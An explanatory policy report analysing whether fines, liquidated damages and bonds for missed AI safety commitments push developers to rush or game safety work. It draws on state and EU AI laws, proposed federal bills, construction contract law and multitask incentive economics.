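# Would Financial Penalties for Missed AI Safety Commitments Cause Corner Cutting?

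## Safety commitments, penalties and what counts as corner cutting

A safety commitment is a developer's promise to do, publish or refrain from something in order to reduce the risks of its AI systems. Developers of the most capable models make most of these promises in a frontier AI framework, a published document explaining how the developer assesses and limits severe risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by the evaluation organization METR.

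Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and some now have legal force. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to publish a framework and follow it, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the campaign group the Midas Project. Developers can be fined for breaching some of these duties, and some proposals would add contract damages or a bond that the developer forfeits after a breach.

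A developer can often avoid a financial penalty without doing the safety work well, even though supporters expect penalties to make developers keep their commitments. Corner cutting means meeting a target by lowering quality that the target does not measure. For example, a developer might run its planned safety tests in half the time and with less care. Gaming means changing the measure, the definition or the record so that the target appears met, as when a developer relabels a model so that the tests no longer apply.

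### Dated deliverables and release conditions

A dated deliverable is a commitment to finish a piece of safety work by a set date. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a deadline of May 10, 2025 for its final safety framework and missed it (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The company released the framework that August.

A release condition is a commitment not to train, use or release a model until the developer has done specified safety work. For example, xAI's August document said the company would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the test has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic failures it is supposed to guard against. Many release conditions are what a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer called if-then commitments. If a model has a given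 dangerous capability, the developer delays deployment or development until certain protections are in place.

A penalty for missing a safety deadline creates different incentives from a penalty for releasing a model before its safety work is done. Suppose a developer has promised a risk assessment by June 30, careful work would take until July 20, and the developer owes $100,000 for each day it is late. Careful work would then cost it $2 million in penalties, and it would save $100,000 for each day it cut from the assessment, whether by hiring more testers or by dropping tests. Now suppose the developer has promised instead not to release the model before the assessment is complete, and owes $2 million if it breaks that promise. It can finish the assessment on July 20 and owe nothing, as long as it holds the model back until then.

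A release condition still creates time pressure, because the company loses sales while it waits. If the model would earn $1 million a day, a twenty-day wait costs $20 million, and managers will want the assessment finished, declared finished or declared unnecessary. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

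An episode at Anthropic illustrates how a deadline can lower the quality of safety work. The company's first framework required a round of model evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says the delay improved the evaluations because staff had time to improve their elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This is weak evidence, because the company was judging its own breach and no money was at stake. Deadlines can also help. Anthropic (2026) publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals, including a policy proposal on outside evaluators due on December 15, 2026, and describes the dates as a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments. It finished one goal, an automated system for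 finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

Some promises mix the two forms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which is a dated deliverable. It must also produce a risk analysis whenever it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, so the company chooses that deadline. For certain internal models, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. A financial penalty for missing that deadline would give the company a reason to finish the analysis quickly, but also to delay the determination.

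Construction damages for lateness resemble penalties for only one kind of safety commitment, the deliverable with a due date. *Timing of Liquidated Damages Recovery and Related Liability Issues* (Assaad and Abdul-Malak, 2020) compared six standard building contracts and found that all six tie the damages to late completion. *Analysis of Liquidated Damages Provisions of Highway Standard Specifications in the USA* (Muiruri, 2022) found that state highway departments do much the same, although Kentucky also charges contractors who fail to update their schedules, which is closer to a charge for a late safety report. Evidence from highways is therefore much more relevant to penalties for late safety work than to penalties for releasing a model too soon.

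### Fines, damages, withheld payment and bonds

The instruments differ in who sets the sum, who holds the money before any breach, and who decides that a breach occurred.

| Instrument | Who sets the sum | Who holds the money | Who decides on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A legislature sets the limits; a court or regulator picks the amount | The firm | A court or regulator |
| Liquidated damages | Buyer and seller, in the contract | The seller, unless the buyer still owes it payments | Usually the buyer's architect or engineer; a court or arbitrator if the parties disagree |
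| Withheld payment | The contract, often as a share of the price | The buyer | The buyer or its architect; a court if the seller sues |
| Performance bond | The contract sets the maximum | A surety, usually a bank or insurer | The surety, when the buyer claims; a court if they disagree |

Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance, often per day, for a breach such as late completion. Assaad and Abdul-Malak show that deducting them takes several steps. Under the British JCT form, the architect must certify that the work is incomplete, and the owner must then give two separate notices before deducting anything. If the architect later grants more time, the owner pays the money back. Under guidance for the international FIDIC form, the damages are usually capped at 5 to 15 percent of the contract price. Once they reach the cap, further delay costs the builder nothing more under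 the clause.

Buyers also keep part of the price, called retainage, until the builder has repaired defects, which gives the builder a financial incentive for quality as well as speed. Holding the money gives the buyer an advantage in a dispute. Aragon's *Liquidated Damages*, a student paper based on two interviews, reports one contractor's account of an owner who kept $700,000 for a delay that the contractor blamed on the weather. The contractor had to sue, and the damages came to about $138,000. The account is anonymous and gives only the contractor's side.

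A performance bond is a guarantee, usually from a third party called a surety, that pays the buyer if the seller doesn't do the promised work. It helps a buyer who no longer owes the seller enough money to deduct from. A regulator similarly has no payment to withhold from an AI developer, because it isn't buying anything. It can fine the developer after a missed commitment or require a bond or deposit beforehand.

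### The rule against contractual penalties

Courts in common-law countries enforce liquidated damages but not contract terms that they class as penalties. In the leading American case, *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a supplier of dried eggs had agreed to have them inspected and ready by May 18, 1942, the first day of a ten-day window in which the government could call for them. The inspection certificates were not ready until May 22. The government did not ask for any eggs until May 26, and the supplier then shipped on time, but the government still deducted ten cents a pound.

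The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the deduction. A sum fixed in advance is enforceable, even if it exceeds the actual loss, as long as it was a fair and reasonable attempt to estimate the loss from a breach when the parties signed. Such sums are especially useful where loss is hard to measure. But this clause could apply only when the eggs arrived on time, and then the late certificates could do no harm. The Court called the clause an "added spur to performance" and held that it was a penalty. Four justices dissented, including Justice Black, who argued that boxcars and ships were scarce in wartime and that the government had good reason to pay for certainty before it chose a shipping date.

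A late risk assessment is much like a late egg certificate. If a customer charged a developer for each day an assessment was overdue, even though the model itself arrived on time, the customer would have to show what loss it had expected from the delay. The Court said the egg case might have been different if the contract had required the supplier to notify the government when the certificates were ready, because that would have suggested that the government used them for planning. A hospital that schedules its own checks around a developer's report would therefore have a stronger case than a customer that just files the report away. Harm to the public is harder to count as an expected loss, because the public is not a party to the contract.

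English law gives the buyer more freedom to set payments for breach. Under the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), a clause fails only if the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other side in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, and a wish to deter does not by itself make a clause penal. Under the same judgment, a court can also treat a deposit as a penalty if the holder keeps it after a breach. If a contract does not oblige a firm to do something but requires it to pay a stated sum if it doesn't, the penalty rule does not apply, although judges look at the substance of the deal and not its label.

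A legislature can still fine developers purely to deter them. In the egg case, the majority stressed that Congress had not authorized penalties for the wartime program.

### Six ways to respond

A firm that faces a penalty for missing a safety commitment can do any of the following, and can combine them:

1. Do the work faster with more resources, such as extra staff or computing time.
2. Cut quality that the target does not measure, for example by testing a model with less effort to draw out its abilities.
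3. Redefine the promise, so that a narrower piece of work satisfies it or the model in question falls outside it.
4. Conceal the miss by backdating, withholding or misreporting the record.
5. Seek an extension.
6. Pay.

People who set a penalty hope it will lead to added resources. Corner cutting is the second response, while redefinition and concealment are forms of gaming. Extensions and payment are harder to judge, since either may be better than rushed work. Building contracts, for example, usually give a contractor more time for delays outside its control, such as unusual weather or changes the owner ordered.

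Developers mostly grant their own extensions. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first phase of a security research project from May 15 to September 30. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company did so because it had shifted the resources to other security work that it expected to do more good. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment, but if it was right, a daily penalty for missing the original date would have pushed the company toward the less useful project.

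### Why builders and arms makers serve as evidence

Penalties for missed AI safety commitments are too new to have much of a record, but buyers of ships, buildings and weapons have charged for lateness for more than a century. In 1904, the British courts upheld a charge of £500 a week for late ships. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Co* (1907), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government had accepted a higher bid for faster delivery, with a daily deduction for delay based on the difference in price. Researchers studying these trades can often measure both delays and defects, but the comparison with AI safety has limits. If time penalties harmed quality on highways, where an engineer checks the road, they would probably harm it in AI safety work as well. Evidence that they did no harm on highways would be less informative, because the engineer's checks might have prevented it.

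A builder works to drawings and specifications, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold or which protections will then be enough. For a period in which it holds a clear lead over competitors, its release condition requires "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether an argument is strong, but they could settle a pavement's thickness by measuring it. A contract or statute can measure less of the quality of safety work than of construction, which leaves more room for corner cutting.

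Construction also has a buyer who loses money when the work is late and has reason to reject bad work, because the buyer will have to live with any faults. By contrast, much of the benefit of AI safety work goes to people who have no contract with the developer, and paying customers may want the model sooner.

Finally, under the FIDIC form, the daily damages stop only when the contractor's work passes an acceptance test by the buyer or an independent inspector. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, with board approval in some cases. The company commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of substantive outcomes. It says no well-established organizations exist to do the fuller review it wants. When the postponed security project came due, Anthropic reported that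 it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal but had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. A builder who left out part of the described work would have needed the engineer's agreement before the damages stopped.

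## Penalties and bonds in current AI laws and proposals

California and the European Union can already fine developers of the most capable AI models for breaching safety duties, and New York will be able to from January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most American penalties are for a missing document, a false statement or a breach of the developer's own framework. Careless safety testing alone does not lead to a fine in California or New York. EU law goes further because it requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their frameworks contain. California, New York and the EU rely on fines and do not require developers to post bonds.

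### State fines for breaking a self-written framework

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework and follow it. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if the developer:

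- breaks its own framework;
- fails to publish or send a required document;
- fails to report a serious safety incident, usually within 15 days; or
- makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance.

The money goes to the state, so anyone a model harms has to bring a separate lawsuit. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaching the law.

The first item on that list is the closest thing in American law to a general penalty for missed safety commitments. If a developer promises in its framework to run an evaluation every six months, skipping one could be a violation. So could releasing a model it had promised there to hold back. But the developer can change its own framework. SB 53 only requires it to publish a materially changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that expects to miss a target can therefore lower the target first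 and risk only criticism. Of the six responses to a penalty, redefining the promise is probably the easiest under this law.

SB 53 also leaves open how to count violations. Suppose again that a developer owes a risk assessment on June 30 and finishes it on July 20. The attorney general could treat the delay as one violation, with a penalty of at most $1 million, or argue that each of the twenty days is a separate violation, for a total of up to $20 million. If the delay is one violation, the developer has no financial reason to hurry once the deadline has passed. Counting each day separately would create a daily charge much like those in building contracts.

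New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. That version also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amendments removed that bar, leaving only the release conditions that developers write for themselves. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

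Neither New York nor California requires an outsider to check developers' safety work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks, reports that New York legislators removed this requirement from their bill after fierce opposition, and that California's legislature added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but took it out before the final vote. Developers in California only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, SB 315.

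### SB 1047 and penalties tied to training cost

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for any later violation at 30 percent. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the caps for the cheapest of them would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

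These fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that filed a document three weeks late without endangering anyone would not have owed them, which would have removed much of the reason to rush paperwork. But a developer could also have neglected its safety protocol for years and owed nothing under this clause, provided the neglect caused none of these harms and created no imminent threat.

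Training cost is easy to verify but measures danger poorly. A developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a smaller fine. Newsom objected to the whole bill on related grounds, saying it selected models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals had all failed to win much support, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

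### The EU's fines

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives misleading answers to a formal request for information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, such as restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market.

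The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Rewriting a framework does not remove these duties, so providers are less able than in California to avoid penalties by redefining their commitments. However, someone must judge whether the work was good enough. To fine a company for a poor evaluation, the Commission must show what a competent one would have looked like, which is much harder than showing that a report was late. A provider might reasonably expect the Commission to pursue the easier cases first.

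The Act also lets the Commission open a dialogue with a provider before demanding a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. When the Commission sets the size of a fine, it must take account of commitments made under the EU's code of practice.

### Daily fines in the FRONTIER Act

Federal legislators have proposed larger penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, whose cosponsors include the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. He and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. The U.S.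 attorney general could sue for the money, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the developers' reports.

The twenty-day delay that might cost $1 million in California could therefore cost $20 million under this bill. Unlike a typical FIDIC building contract, the bill does not cap the total penalty. But $1 million a day is the maximum, so a court could set a much lower figure for a harmless delay.

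The bill's duties grow with the developer's size. A developer would have to publish and follow a framework if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Redefining the promise would be harder than under SB 53 because a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for every framework. An outside auditor, whose pay could not depend on the result, would also check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. A developer could still change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days afterward.

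The strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. After each assessment, a series of deadlines begins:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
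2. Within seven more days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the government a report that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

A developer that misses one of its own deadlines could owe the daily fine, but this part of the FRONTIER Act does not list failing the assessment or leaving a recommended correction undone as violations. A company could therefore owe $10 million for spending ten extra days on a good plan, while it would owe nothing for replying on day 14 with a weak one.

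This is the clearest example in these texts of a penalty that could encourage corner cutting. The verifier's opinion reduces this risk, because the government would learn within weeks that a plan was weak. The verifier also has a reason to be candid. It can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

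Other clauses require a developer to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments, by the day of release. The developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in that report, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The penalty for operating without a current registration is a flat $10,000 a day.

The bill's largest fines would be for breaking a government order to suspend or restrict a model. The commerce secretary could issue such an order to a developer whose model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Anyone who broke the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The developer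 would have to meet the stated criteria for lifting the order or show that the danger had passed, so faster or sloppier testing would not satisfy it.

The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer.

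### Other federal proposals

Several federal texts include daily fines. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, also set penalties of up to $1 million per day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an online commentary on a draft with the same daily maximum, objects that the largest developers could treat such a fine as a cost of doing business.

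The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over material such as code and training data on request, and they could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied. A poor test result would not in itself be a violation. Because the government would run the program, a developer could hardly save money by testing its own model carelessly, but it might still delay telling the government that a system was advanced enough to be covered.

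Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement doesn't give penalty amounts. Transformer reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. According to the same article, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. None of these federal proposals is law.

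The table shows which kinds of events could cost a developer money under each measure. Entries under "release condition" include rules that only require a developer to publish something before release.

| Measure | Sum | Dated deliverable | Release condition | False statement | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes | Yes, including any in the developer's framework | Yes | No |
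| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | Yes, including any in the developer's framework | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes | Yes, if the Commission restricts a model | Yes, to the Commission | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | No | Only with harm or an imminent threat | No | Yes, or an imminent threat |
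| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | No | Yes | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Not announced | Yes, incident reports | Yes, under emergency powers | Not announced | Yes, through liability |

"No" in the last column means only that harm does not trigger the fine. Victims may still be able to sue under ordinary liability law.

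### Warnings and cure periods

The laws and proposals differ widely in how much warning they give developers. SB 53 has no cure period, and neither do the ordinary daily fines in the FRONTIER Act. Before issuing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A first order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. In the EU, the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it.

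Anthropic proposed a more generous rule in 2025. Its plan for a transparency law, offered as a model for state and federal legislators, would give developers 30 days to correct a violation before a penalty applied. This makes some sense for late paperwork, because the developer that needed until July 20 to finish a careful assessment would owe nothing and have no financial reason to drop tests. Over time, though, developers might treat every deadline as 30 days later than the legal date.

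A cure period works much less well when a company breaks a release condition. The company could release a model before finishing its safety work, earn money from it for a month, and complete the work before the penalty began. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it could not take back the copies. A cure period for false statements would be worse still, because a company could wait until someone caught it before correcting the record.

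In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

### The case for penalties

Supporters argue that voluntary promises fail when keeping them becomes expensive. A developer that delays a model for safety work may lose customers to a competitor that does not wait. If it expects the competitor to go ahead, it may also decide that delaying would not make the public safer. Anthropic's release condition, which is strictest when the company has a clear lead, reflects that pressure. A law that fined every developer for the same breach would reduce the advantage of going first.

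Rep. Sara Jacobs says, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy, a Republican, stresses outside checking and wants companies to show they have "done their homework" before wide release, according to Jacobs's office.

The competition argument supports common release conditions better than it supports penalties for breaking self-written promises. Under SB 53, two developers can make different commitments, and the one that promised more can be fined for more. A fine for breaking a framework could therefore put a cautious company at a disadvantage, unless a regulator also sets a minimum for everyone, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

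### The case against penalties, and strict liability

Developers mostly defend flexibility. CSIS suggests they support lighter frameworks because they want to make decisions that fit their own products and business models, not necessarily because they want to do less safety work. The argument for flexibility has some merit while nobody knows which tests will matter in two years, since a binding promise to run a particular test may keep staff busy with it after a better one appears. Opponents in the Trump administration worry more about innovation, and the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

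Other critics want developers to pay for harm instead of for missed procedures. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage its activity causes even if it took reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known version of this argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Regulators must know which precautions work before they can require them, but a developer that expected to pay for accidents would have a reason to find those precautions itself.

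Strict liability gives a developer much less reason to cut corners than a fine for lateness does. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, so the developer's expected liability is $10 million. Careful testing that halved that chance would cut the expected liability by $5 million. A rushed test that produced the same paperwork but left the danger unchanged would not reduce it.

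The incentive shrinks if the company cannot pay. A developer with only $2 billion would lose no more than that in the accident, so the same careful testing would be worth $1 million to it, though its benefit to society would still be $5 million. Weil proposes requiring liability insurance and awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Courts would then charge developers for extreme risks while the companies could still pay. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model caused their loss, which may be difficult when a criminal used several tools.

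Liability and fines can work together. In assessing one policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations, but that the blueprint states this only as a principle, without a workable legal standard. Legislators have begun to work on that problem. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

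## Why a penalty on one outcome can lower quality on another

The economic argument that a penalty for lateness could damage safety work comes from research on how to pay people for jobs with several parts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a principal, such as an employer or buyer, who can measure only some of what an agent does. In their opening example, teachers paid according to their students' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on creative thinking and writing. A safety team with a deadline faces a similar choice, because anyone can check the date on a risk assessment but few people can tell how hard the team looked for dangers.

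### The multitask model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into speed, t₁, and into care, t₂. The principal can measure speed but not care. Effort has a private cost to the agent, C(t₁, t₂). The principal pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured speed. A charge for each week late has the same effect as a bonus for each week saved, because the fixed sum doesn't influence effort.

The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. For speed, that means the marginal cost equals α. Nobody pays for care, so the agent stops where the marginal cost of care is zero. The agent can still take a good deal of care, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in their work and will do some of it without incentive pay.

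A higher α always buys more speed. Its effect on care depends on how the two tasks interact. If hurrying makes care more costly, as when a small team has to choose between writing the report and running more tests, the tasks are substitutes. If it makes care cheaper, they are complements. A simple cost function that fits the model is:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁·t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

The last two terms stand for the staff's own motivation, and c is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. Solving for the agent's best choice gives these levels of effort:

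| Charge for slowness (α) | Tasks compete (c = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (c = 0) | Tasks support each other (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Speed 4, care 4 | Speed 6, care 6 | Speed 12, care 12 |
| 3 | Speed 8, care 2 | Speed 9, care 6 | Speed 16, care 14 |
| 6 | Speed 12, care 0 | Speed 12, care 6 | Speed 20, care 16 |

A principal who knew this would choose α to account for the side effect. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is α = B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of speed and of care. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are the amounts by which one more unit of speed and of care, respectively, raise the marginal cost of care. In the example above, C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5 when the tasks compete, so the best charge for slowness is zero if care is worth twice as much as speed. If care is worth more than that, the principal should pay the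 agent to slow down.

The conclusion is stronger when the agent cares only about total effort, so that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Any reward for speed, however small, then shifts all the effort from care to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without some care, the best contract of this type pays a fixed fee with no incentive.

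They use this result to explain why contracts for remodeling a home seldom charge for delay, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the homeowner's life, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and monitor its quality. They cite no contract data for the comparison, and they acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners change the design so often that a fixed completion date would lose its force. If their account is right, a risk assessment is more like a home remodel than a commercial building, because the customer cannot write down in advance everything that good work would include.

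### When a deadline penalty leaves quality intact

A penalty for lateness need not reduce care if careful work also saves time. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, describes one that found shorter schedules on projects that removed defects more effectively, since very faulty programs get stuck in testing. An AI developer might similarly save weeks by building reliable automated evaluations early. But the review also concludes that programmers on compressed schedules usually skip some reviewing, testing or documentation. Careful work may therefore save time over a year but still make it harder to meet a deadline two weeks away.

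Inspection can also protect quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay workers by the piece often monitor quality closely. If a careless risk assessment did not count as delivered, the developer would keep paying the late charge until it did the work properly. This depends on an inspector who can recognize a careless assessment. If the inspector only checked that every chapter was present, the developer could still pass with careless work.

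Staff who care about safety offer some protection too, but their concern for quality has to be large compared with the penalty, or the people doing the tests have to be insulated from it. In the example above, staff are motivated to be careful from the start, yet a penalty of 3 still halves their care when the tasks compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. A developer could insulate its evaluators from the deadline by making one team answerable for filing reports on time and keeping the evaluators' pay and promotions independent of the date. The separation would be imperfect, since the first team cannot file until the evaluators finish. Holmstrom and Milgrom have the same reservation about factory work, where a worker may always be able to go faster by being less careful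 about detail.

### When skipping a check pays

The same conflict can arise over a single safety check. A developer that has run out of time and looks only at its own costs will skip the check when

P·w > q·F + L

where P is the charge per week late, w is the number of late weeks that skipping saves, q is the chance that someone discovers the omission, F is the sanction if they do, and L is the developer's own expected loss from going without the check, for example through accidents or lawsuits.

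With P at $1 million, w at three weeks, F at $10 million and L at $0.5 million, skipping the check saves $3 million and costs $10 million × q plus $0.5 million, so it pays if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. Only weeks after the deadline count toward w. If a three-week check starts two weeks before the deadline, skipping it saves just $1 million, and the developer would skip it only if the chance of discovery were below 5 percent.

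A larger late charge makes skipping the work more attractive. If P doubles to $2 million, skipping saves money as long as the chance of discovery is below 55 percent. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, three weeks of delay would cost $21 million, so the developer would save money by skipping the work even if it were certain to face the $10 million sanction. A legislature that raises the late charge therefore also has to raise the sanction for skipped work or the chance of discovering it.

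A careless check is harder to detect than a missing one because it leaves much the same paperwork as a careful one. Suppose an inspector has a 30 percent chance of noticing a missing check but only a 5 percent chance of noticing a careless one. Skipping the check saves $3 million but has an expected cost of $3.5 million, so the developer won't skip it. A careless check that takes one week instead of three saves $2 million and, if L is still $0.5 million, has an expected cost of only $1 million, so the penalty leads the developer to cut corners without openly breaching its commitment.

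A developer's own exposure to harm can determine whether skipping a check is profitable. In the earlier liability example, careful testing reduced one developer's expected liability by $5 million. With L at that amount, skipping a check to save $3 million would be a mistake even if nobody could discover it. For the developer with only $2 billion to lose, testing reduced expected liability by just $1 million, so skipping the check would be profitable if the chance of discovery was below 20 percent.

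### Pressure to release the model

A release condition involves much larger sums, because the developer gains from every week that it releases early. Suppose each week is worth $50 million and the fine for releasing before the safety work is complete is $1 million. Releasing one week early then leaves the developer $49 million better off, even if it is certain to be caught. Only its own expected loss from an unsafe release could make it wait. To deter a release three weeks early, the fine would have to exceed $150 million if the regulator caught every breach, or $600 million if it caught one in four.

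Most of the American penalties described above are far smaller, including the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $7 million a week. The bill's penalty for breaking an emergency order could reach $70 million a week, which would outweigh the gain, but it would apply only after the government had issued the order. In the EU, the €300 million maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover would outweigh almost six weeks of early release at €50 million a week.

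The cost of a week's delay is hard to know. If customers wait for the model, the developer gets the revenue later and loses relatively little. If they move to a competitor and stay there, the developer may lose more than the sales it would have made during the delay.

When an assessment holds up a release, a deadline penalty adds little to the existing pressure. A late charge of $1 million a week would raise the cost of delay in the example from $50 million to $51 million. The developer already has far more reason to hurry than the $10 million sanction can offset, so removing the late charge would not protect quality either. The charge matters more for work that no release depends on, such as a periodic report on a model already on sale or a long-term security project. For such work, the charge could be the main financial reason to hurry, and so the main reason to cut corners.

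OpenAI's testing of its o3 model shows that developers can feel this pressure even without a fine for lateness. According to a Financial Times story summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for o3. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Better tools could explain some of the shorter schedule, but not the complaint about resources.

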